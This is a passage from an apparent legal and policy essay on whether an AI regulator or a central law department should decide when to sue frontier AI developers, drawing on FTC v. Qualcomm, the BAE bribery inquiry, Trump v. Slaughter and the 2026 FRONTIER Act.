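The available figures do not show how well these arrangements work. In the 2007 fiscal year, the EPA referred 278 cases to the Justice Department, which filed 127 civil complaints, according to *Civil Environmental Enforcement Litigation*. These totals do not establish how many referrals the department rejected, because some complaints probably came from earlier years' referrals, and the department may have settled other cases or still been preparing them when the year ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2013) gives 215 referrals for the 2012 fiscal year but not their outcomes.

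The evidence on the FTC is vaguer. Days and colleagues wrote that on "numerous occasions" the department had sued after the 45 days ran out, without objection from the FTC, and that on others the FTC had sued after the department declined. They gave no numbers for either.

If the regulator brought few cases, it would be hard to tell why. The department might be filing promptly because it knows that the regulator can sue if it does not. Or the regulator might be referring only cases that it expects the department to like, as the FDA's lawyers told Daval they did. To tell which, a legislature would need a record of the cases that the regulator considered referring but dropped, as well as a count of referrals and their outcomes.

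## Conflicts with the government's other interests in a developer

The central law department may also turn down a good case because another part of the government needs something from the developer. A frontier developer can be a supplier to the state, a national champion abroad and a political opponent at the same time. Each relationship gives someone in government a reason to want or oppose a lawsuit.

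An agency that buys a developer's models loses a service if a court takes them offline, and has to pay for a replacement. Its staff may therefore prefer to resolve a problem privately than to have the government sue. But the agency can also want a suit, for instance if the developer misled it about safeguards.

Defence ministries have the same interest, but they have fewer substitutes and more at stake. In 2026 the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, mainly through a system made by Palantir, and relied on it heavily to choose targets in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Removing such a model during a war could lead to deaths. The officials best placed to judge that risk work for the ministry that wants to keep the model, and much of their evidence is secret.

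A government that promotes its developers abroad may worry that foreign customers will see a lawsuit as a warning about the product. In the United States, this conflict exists inside the Justice Department. The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) points out that the department can pursue AI companies for fraud or security failures, but also runs a task force that challenges state AI laws. Lawyers who have attacked a state's rules as a burden on the industry might hesitate to argue for a broad reading of a federal reporting duty.

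Ministers may be drawn to a weak case against a developer during a political dispute with it, or want to avoid a strong case once the dispute has ended. For example, a government that had just persuaded a developer to let officials test its models before release might not want the regulator to sue the company the same month.

### Legitimate reasons, favouritism and retaliation

Some of these interests are good reasons not to sue, and they are part of the general argument for giving the government one position in court. Officials make a legitimate judgment when they weigh the harm a suit would do to the public against what it would achieve. They show favouritism when they spare a developer because of who it is or whom it supports, and they retaliate when they punish it on the same grounds. They can cite national security in all three situations, so the stated reason alone does little to show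 which one applies.

One useful check on a reason for leniency is whether it would apply to a competitor in the same position. Military dependence on a model would count in favour of any supplier. Another is whether the reason fits the remedy. The military's need for a model is a reason to keep it running, but not a reason to spare the developer a penalty for a late report. It also helps to know whether a responsible official recorded the reason and the evidence before the decision or only after somebody challenged it.

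The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows how courts handle such questions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, the president and the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. At a hearing, a government lawyer cited the security risk that Anthropic might alter its software so that it failed to work as the military expected.

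That worry could justify removing Claude from military systems, but it is much harder to see why it would justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for payroll. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment in an act of political retribution, according to Raw Story's *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). She ruled for Anthropic again in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record the government had submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

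An appeals court in Washington had meanwhile refused to pause a related designation made under a different rule. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It was deciding only whether to grant immediate relief, so the two courts did not necessarily disagree about the government's reasons. The case was still pending in late August.

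### A suit that the defence ministry opposes

Suppose the developer in the late-report case also supplies the model that sorts the military's satellite images. The regulator wants the $30 million penalty and an injunction taking the model offline until an auditor approves the developer's new reporting procedures, which would take 60 days. The defence ministry objects that it would need nine months to replace the model.

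Under central control, the ministry can make its case privately to the law department, which may then decline the referral. This avoids a dangerous gap in the country's defences if the ministry is right. But if the ministry is exaggerating to avoid an inconvenience, the developer escapes a justified suit and the regulator may never learn why. Under regulator control, the suit can go ahead, but the regulator's staff may lack the clearance to examine the ministry's evidence and may discount a danger that is not their responsibility.

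Narrowing the suit is often better than dropping it. The regulator could exempt the satellite system from the injunction and still seek the whole penalty, because paying a fine does not require shutting down a model. The ministry would need a separate objection to the penalty, such as evidence that it would bankrupt the supplier. A law department that is free to drop the case has little reason to look for a narrower remedy.

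### FTC v. Qualcomm

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faced opposition from the defence establishment in a case that it controlled. In 2017 it sued Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for phones and licenses the patents behind them, for breaking competition law. Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019. She ordered Qualcomm to renegotiate its licences worldwide and to stop requiring customers to take a licence before they could buy chips. The Justice Department had asked her to hold a separate hearing on the remedy first, but she did not. She also refused to suspend her order while Qualcomm appealed, according to Law360's *FTC Facing Qualcomm Alone as Trump Admin Turns on Case* (2019).

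On July 16, 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the appeals court to grant Qualcomm the partial suspension it had requested. The department did not need the FTC's permission, because section 517 of title 28 lets the Attorney General send lawyers to represent the interests of the United States in a pending case. The department's *United States’ Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm’s Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) mostly concerned competition law. The department argued that high prices are not illegal in themselves, that Qualcomm had no duty to license its rivals, and that the order covered markets for 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, which the trial had not examined.

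Two officials made the security argument in declarations attached to the filing. Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense responsible for buying equipment, said that Qualcomm held classified contracts and was the only supplier on some secret projects. She argued that losing licensing revenue would reduce its research and weaken its influence over the technical standards for 5G. China would then fill the gap, she said, which would likely benefit Huawei among other companies and raise the risk of espionage. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, added that the industry would settle critical standards within two years and that foreign companies' gains might be irreversible. The Justice Department concluded that preventing even a risk to national security was reason enough to wait.

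The first steps of this argument are the least certain. Neither official estimated how much revenue Qualcomm would lose or how much research it would cancel. Lord warned about measures that "inappropriately" limited the company, but the appeal was about whether the judge's order was appropriate. The department also conceded that a win on appeal would limit the losses. Still, the court had to decide only whether to delay parts of the order, and a modest risk can justify a delay. Qualcomm's *Reply in Support of Motion for Partial Stay of Injunction Pending Appeal* (2019) cited the two departments' warnings near the start.

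The appeals court suspended the disputed parts of the order in August 2019 and noted that the government was divided. A year later it reversed Koh's ruling and cancelled the injunction on competition law grounds, so the security argument may have influenced the suspension but does not explain the reversal. The FTC chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Because the FTC had its own litigation authority, the Justice Department could not drop or settle the case, but it could argue for the other side. The department's objection reached the court in a public document, with named officials attesting to the facts, and the FTC could answer it. If the department had controlled the case, it could have acted on the same objection by not pursuing it.

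### The BAE Systems investigation

In Britain, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, an independent prosecutor, himself stopped an investigation of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The office investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, and its director decides which cases to pursue under the supervision of the Attorney General, a member of the government. According to the High Court of Justice's *Corner House Research SFO* (2008), a team of lawyers, accountants and police officers began investigating BAE on July 30, 2004, looking for bribes connected with its contracts in Saudi Arabia.

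In late 2005 the office demanded details of BAE's payments. The company urged the Attorney General to end the investigation, arguing that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia. He consulted other ministers, who warned of damage to security and trade, but the investigation continued. After investigators tried to obtain Swiss bank records in 2006, Saudi representatives threatened to end cooperation on intelligence and abandon a planned purchase of fighter jets. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the Attorney General on December 8 about the dangers of continuing. The British ambassador to Saudi Arabia told the office's director, Robert Wardle, that British lives were at risk. Wardle ended the investigation on December 14.

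Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision, and the High Court ruled it unlawful on April 10, 2008. The New Law Journal's *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008) summarised the ruling as requiring a director to exercise independent judgment and to satisfy the court that he had done everything reasonable to resist a threat. The judges feared that giving in too easily would encourage more threats.

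The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling on July 30. The five judges ruled on whether the law allowed Wardle to make this decision, not on whether they would have made it themselves. They held that he could lawfully conclude that the public interest in protecting British lives outweighed the public interest in pursuing the alleged bribery. He had taken advice from the ambassador and the Attorney General but had made the decision himself.

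The campaigners also relied on Article 5 of an international convention against bribery, which bars prosecutors from being influenced by economic interests or relations with another state. Wardle had said he was complying with it. The Lords did not settle what the article meant, because they accepted that he would have ended the investigation even if he had thought doing so breached the convention.

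Wardle said he had given no weight to commercial interests. Yet the Saudi threat covered both intelligence, which bore on public safety, and the fighter jets, which bore on BAE's profits. Ending the investigation protected both, so nobody could tell from the outcome alone which had mattered. A developer could put an AI regulator in a similar position by threatening to withdraw its model from the armed forces. Even if the regulator controlled the decision to sue, its head would still have to work out whether the danger was real.

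The British courts at least examined Wardle's reasons. In the United States, the presumption from *Heckler v. Chaney* would probably have ended the campaigners' case before any judge examined those reasons.

### A suit that the regulator considers baseless

Now suppose the developer reports its incident on day 3, within the deadline. The regulator examines the logs and finds no breach. The developer's chief executive has recently criticised the government, and political leaders want to sue. They point to an engineer's message from four days before day 0, which they say proves the company already knew.

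If political leaders want to sue a developer that the regulator has found not to be in breach, central control lets them press the law department to file. The developer's lawyers would cite the regulator's finding and probably win, but perhaps only after a year of legal costs and worried investors. Under regulator control, the regulator can refuse to sue. That protects an innocent developer, but if the regulator had grown too close to the industry, the leaders' demand would be a legitimate correction. Outsiders would struggle to tell an honest finding of no breach from a captured regulator's excuse unless somebody published the evidence.

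### How two models went offline without a lawsuit

Political leaders who cannot sue a developer may be able to act against it under another statute. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter about its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not block only foreign users in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

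Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

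Other agencies did not review the decision beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

Lawyers disagreed about whether these grounds were sufficient. Mayer Brown noted that the bureau's own published opinions had said remote use of cloud software was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that the second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals in general. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On June 23, one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

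The two sides also disagreed about the cause. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about users bypassing the models' safeguards, and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process.

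On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reported some observers' suspicion that the government had targeted Anthropic because of its dispute with the military, but found it unclear why the government had singled out the company. The public evidence does not establish retaliation, but it does not rule it out either, because the department published no standard that would show whether a competitor's model with the same weakness would have received the same letter. OpenAI was also under pressure. It had gone through government reviews of a model and called the reviews unsustainable.

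An AI regulator with sole power to sue could not have prevented any of this, because the Commerce Department never had to go to court. To close such routes, a legislature would have to say so in the statute, as some 2026 drafts do.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC opened its investigation of AI companies under a much older law, the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that an FTC official told the New York Post that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had launched it some weeks earlier.

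On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency sought documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. If the FTC found a breach, the 45-day rule would apply to a suit for civil penalties but not to one for an injunction.

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created to deal with advanced AI. He therefore leads an agency that investigates AI companies while helping to run the president's policy towards them. The president has called fears about AI a hoax, but has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. These facts create a possible conflict of interest, but they do not show that it affected the inquiry. The official told Reuters that Ferguson's concerns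 predated the attack on Hugging Face, and the inquiry covers competing developers. Both points make it less likely that the agency set out to punish one company, though they come largely from the agency itself. A better test will be whether the agency treats similar conduct by different developers alike.

### Which arrangement prevents which error

The government can err by failing to bring a justified suit or by bringing an unjustified one. The table shows how the main arrangements would handle the satellite case, in which the defence ministry objects, and the case of the critical chief executive, in which the regulator finds no breach.

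| Who decides | The defence ministry objects to a suit | Political leaders want a suit |
|---|---|---|
| Central law department | The ministry can have a justified suit stopped in private | The department can file a baseless suit |
| Regulator | The regulator can sue despite a real danger to defence | The regulator can refuse, rightly or wrongly |
| Regulator, after a right of first refusal | The department can take the case and settle it cheaply | The department has no case to take unless the regulator offers one |
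| Regulator, after consultation | The ministry can object but cannot forbid the suit | The regulator can refuse, rightly or wrongly |
| Both offices must agree | Either office can stop a justified suit | A baseless suit needs two willing offices |
| Either office may sue | The regulator can go ahead alone | The department can go ahead alone |

Each of the last two arrangements reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each office wrongly opposes 20 percent of justified suits and wrongly favours 10 percent of unjustified ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both offices must agree, they block 36 percent of justified suits and bring 1 percent of unjustified ones. If either may sue alone, they block 4 percent of justified suits and bring 19 percent of unjustified ones.

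Judges can correct some of these mistakes, but mostly after somebody has filed. They can dismiss a baseless claim or exempt a military system from an injunction, but they can rarely do anything when no office brings a justified suit. This favours letting the regulator sue and having the defence ministry put its objections to the judge, under seal if they are secret. The burden would fall partly on developers, who would sometimes have to defend themselves for a year against a claim that a second office would have stopped.

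The calculation also assumes that the two offices make mistakes independently. If one president can dismiss the heads of both, the same political pressure can lead both offices to make the same mistake, and requiring both to consent gives a developer much less protection.

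## Presidential control of American regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason, just as he could already dismiss the Attorney General. He could almost certainly dismiss the head of a federal AI regulator too, whatever its statute said.

The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He accused them of none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in a trial court, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling and took up the case.

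In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the restriction violated the separation of powers. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction. Courts had at first applied that decision broadly to protect members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

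### How a power to sue leads to a power to dismiss

The argument starts from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had let its own leaders choose most of the Federal Election Commission's voting members, and had given the commission the power to sue people who broke campaign finance law. The Court held that officials chosen this way could not bring such suits, because enforcing the law in court is an executive task. They could still gather and publish information, because that only helps Congress legislate.

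*Buckley* was about who may appoint the officials who sue, and it did not decide who may dismiss them. The FTC kept suing companies for another fifty years under commissioners whom the president could not dismiss at will. The majority in *Slaughter* needed two more steps to reason from *Buckley* to at-will dismissal.

The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president, and the majority reads this as giving him all of it. The framers considered a plural executive and rejected it, partly because voters could not tell which member of a council to blame for a bad decision. The majority also reasons that a president cannot enforce every law himself, so he relies on officials who use his power rather than their own. If he could not dismiss them, they could use it against his wishes. The majority finds support in the debates of 1789, when Congress set up the first departments, and in *Myers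 v. United States* (1926), which upheld a president's dismissal of a postmaster.

Chief Justice Roberts then listed the FTC's powers. It makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases in-house and files civil suits for the United States. In those suits it can choose freely between injunctions, penalties and refunds, and Roberts mentioned a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Quoting *Buckley*, he placed the "discretionary power to seek judicial relief" at the core of executive authority.

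Because Roberts called all of these functions executive, Congress could not make an AI regulator independent simply by leaving its lawsuits to the Justice Department. If the regulator still wrote binding rules or imposed fines, the president could probably dismiss its head anyway, leaving it with neither independence nor litigation authority.

### The dissent and a different remedy

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, mainly disputed that executive power implies a power to dismiss officials at will. The only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. She argued that the House debated in 1789 whether a president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an official, but did not decide whether Congress could limit his reasons. *Myers* also concerned the Senate's consent. From 1887 onwards, Congress had created dozens of agencies whose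 members were protected from dismissal at will, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws.

Her case looks stronger on the events of 1789. She cites scholars who broadly favour presidential power but agree that the House left the question of limits open. The majority replies that if dismissal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot restrict it in any way. It infers this from the structure of the Constitution, and the historical record cannot settle whether the inference is right. Either way, a legislator drafting an AI law has to work with the majority's answer.

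Sotomayor also suggested that if Congress had given the FTC too much executive power over the years, the Court could have struck down the excess and kept the commissioners' protection from removal. The government had cited suits for civil penalties as an example of the added powers, so the FTC might have lost some of its litigation authority under this remedy but kept its independence. The majority instead ended the FTC's independence and left its litigation authority in place.

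Justice Gorsuch warned in a concurring opinion that a president can now coordinate agencies that used to act separately. A company that fends off a communications investigation, he wrote, might next face a hostile FTC rule, then a workplace safety hearing, then a prosecution for an offence that the securities regulator had created. Frontier developers are exposed to this because they deal with many agencies. An AI regulator with its own lawyers would give a president who disliked a developer another way to pressure it.

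### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, keep their protection from dismissal without cause. President Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes her as the first governor to face dismissal in the bank's 111 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the justices let her stay in office while she challenges her dismissal, because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to answer. They did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify dismissal.

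The government had not asked the Court to strike down the protection itself, but the majority upheld it to avoid leaving the public in doubt about the central bank. It relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had created and kept largely outside the president's control. Private shareholders, for example, controlled the directors of the First Bank. The majority concluded that the Federal Reserve belongs to the same tradition.

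In *The Constitution Is Not a Suicide Pact*, Sunstein objects that the early banks had nothing like the modern Federal Reserve's functions. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the exception depends on a very narrow agreement.

An AI regulator could try to claim a similar exception by arguing that political interference with incident reports might do as much harm as interference with interest rates. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. The regulator could also point out that the Federal Reserve's governors remain protected from removal even though the Fed has enforcement powers. By Sotomayor's account, the Fed can secure civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, the same maximum as in the late-report case.

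The claim would very probably fail. The Congressional Research Service expects the justices to look for precedents from the founding era, and no early Congress set up a body that supervised a dangerous new technology and sued its makers. The penalty argument is not much better, because Sotomayor raised penalty powers as a problem that the majority had left unsolved. Before the ruling, Bamzai and Nielson (2025) argued that monetary policy does not itself give the president power over the central bank's leaders, since Congress can influence it through private bank operations. That reasoning could protect officials who buy and sell assets, but not those who file lawsuits.

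### Executive Order 14215

A president who can dismiss a regulator's head can also tell the regulator what to argue. President Trump claimed this power in Executive Order 14215 in February 2025, more than a year before *Slaughter*. As Fischer reports, the order forbids anyone in the executive branch, when acting officially, to advance a reading of the law that "contravenes the President or the Attorney General's opinion on a matter of law". It also requires the White House budget office to check regulators' spending commitments regularly against the president's priorities. Gorsuch noted that the order extended White House review of major new rules to many independent agencies.

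In the late-report case, suppose the Attorney General issues an opinion that a developer "discovers" an incident only when a second team confirms it. The regulator's lawyers could no longer allege discovery on day 0, because a complaint is an official statement of a legal position. They could still sue, but only over the ten-day delay. The Attorney General would have decided the most important point in the case without taking it over. The regulator could not avoid this by defining "discovered" in a rule, since the White House might review the rule and the Attorney General's opinion would still apply.

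The order restricts what the regulator may argue, but its part about legal opinions does not require the regulator to get permission to sue. It has no effect until the president or the Attorney General takes a position, so the regulator still decides questions that neither has noticed. Judges are not bound by the order and could read the statute differently, though they would be less likely to if nobody on the government's side argued for that reading. A later president could also cancel the order in a day. These limits would be of little help to the regulator if the opinion arrived a week before trial.

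### The Justice Department's next target

In November 2025, Brett Shumate of the Justice Department complained about agencies that run their own cases. According to Fischer, he added that this might change "if all these removal cases turn out in the president's favor". The president won *Slaughter* but lost *Cook*, so the administration now has the removal power Shumate was waiting for at nearly every agency except the Federal Reserve.

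A president who wanted to act on his remark would have several options. He could ask Congress to repeal the statutes that let agencies sue, which would be the most durable change but also the slowest. The Justice Department could argue in court that the statutes are unconstitutional, since the majority in *Slaughter* wrote that the power to sue may not be "cleaved off from the Executive Branch". This argument looks weak, because an agency whose head the president can dismiss is inside the executive branch.

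The president could most easily control agency litigation by instructing agency heads to clear every complaint and brief with the Justice Department before filing. This would need no new law, and the president could dismiss any head who refused. Where a statute gives an agency exclusive authority over some kinds of case, as the FTC's does, a compliant head could invite the department to take them. Anyone challenging a resulting decision not to sue would face the presumption from *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts cannot review such decisions.

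### Whether the power to sue still matters

If the president can dismiss a regulator's head at any time, it may seem to matter little who holds litigation authority, because the head would follow the president's wishes on whether to sue.

This is right about open conflicts. Before *Slaughter*, a protected head could refuse an order to drop the late-report case, and a court might have kept that person in office. Now the president can dismiss the head and expect a more compliant successor to drop the case. The head will usually know this and may not file at all. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026) describes the ruling as expanding the president's influence over agencies' enforcement priorities as well as their leadership. The ruling also weakens shared control, because the FTC's right to sue when the Justice Department has not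 responded within 45 days is of little use if the president can forbid the FTC to use it. Only officials outside the federal government, such as state attorneys general, can still sue over his objection without risking their jobs.

The president can now also fire a regulator's head for refusing to bring a bad case. If he wants to sue a developer whose chief executive has criticised him, he can replace a head who finds no breach with one who does. A judge would still decide the case, and the developer could cite the firing as evidence of retaliation.

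But few government decisions involve an open conflict with the president. Long before *Slaughter*, Congress had given litigation authority to agencies whose heads he could dismiss at will. Fischer mentions the Labor Department, which can represent itself in court. Litigation authority determined whether such an agency or the Justice Department made the decision when the president had not expressed a view, though it never protected the agency from him.

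The value of litigation authority depends on how often the president blocks a case. Suppose the regulator wants to bring ten cases over several years and the president blocks two. If the regulator controls litigation, the other eight go ahead. If the Justice Department controls it and takes up one referral in four, only two of those eight go ahead, so litigation authority adds six lawsuits. If the president blocks nine of the ten, it adds less than one on average.

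An AI regulator would probably be closer to the second case than regulators of food or household goods are, because it would oversee a few famous developers. Still, a White House would be less tempted to intervene in a dispute over a late report than in a suit to take a popular model offline.

Litigation authority also affects how easily the public can see that a case has been stopped. Under central control, the department can stop a case by leaving a referral unanswered. If the regulator controls its own litigation, somebody has to tell it to stop, and if its head refuses, the president has to dismiss that person and take the criticism. In 1973 the Attorney General and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, which was national news by the next morning.

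A private phone call would leave less of a trace, and a regulator's head who guesses what the president wants can act without one. Pressure is hardest to hide once the regulator has filed, because withdrawing a lawsuit leaves a record in court. A regulator that expects interference therefore has a reason to file early, possibly before its evidence is ready.

Congress could make interference more conspicuous by putting a commission in charge. If all five members had voted to sue, dismissing one of them would not change the result. The president would have to persuade or replace a majority, or dismiss so many members that the commission could no longer act, which would also halt cases he supported. These obstacles might not deter a president. Trump dismissed both of the FTC's Democrats at once, and by the time of the ruling the commission had only two members left.

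The regulator's expertise might also survive, because a new head would inherit the engineers who understand the incident logs and the lawyers who have tried similar cases. If central government controlled litigation, the regulator would keep its engineers but have few experienced trial lawyers to pass on. Federal employment law normally protects such staff from arbitrary dismissal, except in posts that involve making or advocating policy. Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that applies this exception to tens of thousands more posts, at independent agencies as well as ordinary ones. It is unclear whether a trial lawyer or a model tester at an AI regulator would count as a policy employee.

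The ruling itself may threaten them further. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language is "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Trial lawyers who feared for their jobs would be less likely to object to filing a baseless complaint or dropping a sound one.

### Questions the Court left open

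The majority did not define the limits of executive power, because it thought the FTC fell well within them. Congress might still be able to protect members of a body that only investigates and informs from removal. The majority wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and cited *Buckley*. Such an AI incident board could examine the engineers' messages in the late-report case and publish a finding that discovery came on day 0. It could not sue, but if a department then alleged that discovery came on day 20, the department would have to explain the difference in public. However, if the board mainly supplied evidence to prosecutors and regulators, a court might decide that it was helping to enforce the law rather than helping Congress.

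The Court also reserved judgment on specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Congress might therefore be able to protect members of a separate tribunal for AI penalty cases from removal by the president, though the jury problem from *Jarkesy* would remain. Sotomayor complained that the majority had not explained why such bodies might be different, or how to treat agencies that mostly decide cases but also do other work.

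Congress could also give the power to sue to a lower-ranking official, such as the regulator's chief litigator, and protect that official, rather than the head, from removal. An 1886 decision, *United States v. Perkins*, allowed Congress to protect some officials whom department heads appoint. The majority in *Slaughter* neither endorsed nor overruled it. But the government accepted at the hearing that its reasoning would also apply to such officials, and a litigator who sues for the United States would be an obvious target. Justice Thomas declined to join the part of the opinion that left room for exceptions, so he, at least, may be unwilling to accept more.

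The justices did not decide what should happen to an agency's powers when its removal protection is struck down. In earlier cases the Court had struck down only the protection and left the rest of the statute in place. Roberts wrote that the dissenters could argue for a different result in a case that raised the question. Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known that presidents would control it, and noted that Congress has difficulty taking power back because a president can veto the attempt.

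A new AI law could include a fallback clause to settle whether the regulator can still sue if a court strikes down its head's protection from removal. If legislators wanted the regulator to sue only while its head was independent, the clause could end its litigation authority on the day of the ruling and return its cases to the Justice Department. But the president also controls the department, so its lawyers would be no more independent than the regulator's. Legislators who want cases to continue when the president has expressed no view would do better to let the regulator keep its power to sue even if its head loses protection.

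## Who could sue under the federal bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the leading federal bill of 2026, would give its regulator no power to sue, so it would not need such a fallback clause. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, review incident reports and license private inspectors of AI companies. Only the Attorney General, and state attorneys general who sign up for the role, could sue a developer.

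The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their duties grow with their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report serious incidents, and publish an accurate report with each new model |
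| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate |

### What the Under Secretary could not do

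The late-report case would be much the same under this bill. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and section 4 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a breach. The 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The two sides would therefore argue over whether the engineers knew enough on day 0 or only on day 20.

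The Under Secretary could not easily settle that argument with a rule. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. The authority mostly covers the content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and the procedure for filing reports. Judges would have to decide what counts as a reasonable belief, mainly in cases the Attorney General chose to bring.

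Sections 4, 5 and 8 each let the Attorney General sue, and none of them mentions the Under Secretary's lawyers, so the default of central control would apply. The Attorney General need not consult the Under Secretary before suing, settling or turning down a case. A state attorney general who sues under section 4 must send the Under Secretary a notice and a copy of the complaint, but no such requirement applies to the federal government's suits.

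The Under Secretary would also struggle to collect evidence, because the bill includes no subpoena power. A very large developer must give the office the unredacted version of a verifier's report on request, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing, so the Under Secretary would need the Attorney General to seek an injunction if the developer refused. To get the incident logs, the Under Secretary would do better to order an extra assessment, which the bill allows after a serious incident. The verifier could then demand the developer's records, and a developer that refused would risk a penalty of $1 million a day. This would not work for smaller developers, because they have no verifier.

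Critics suspect that the office would be weak. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for coverage. The Under Secretary's position appears only in the bill's list of definitions, and the bill's only money for staff comes from fees that cover the cost of registering developers.

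An earlier version, Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, was more generous. The discussion draft, which they released on June 4, would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Using an existing office also suited the White House. In March it had told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

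Having the Justice Department bring the lawsuits spares a small new office the cost of trial lawyers, and the jury-trial problem from *Jarkesy* doesn't arise if courts impose the penalties. But neither advantage is a reason to let the Attorney General settle a case without consulting the officials who understand the incident logs, and requiring that consultation would add almost no burden.

### Referrals from private verifiers

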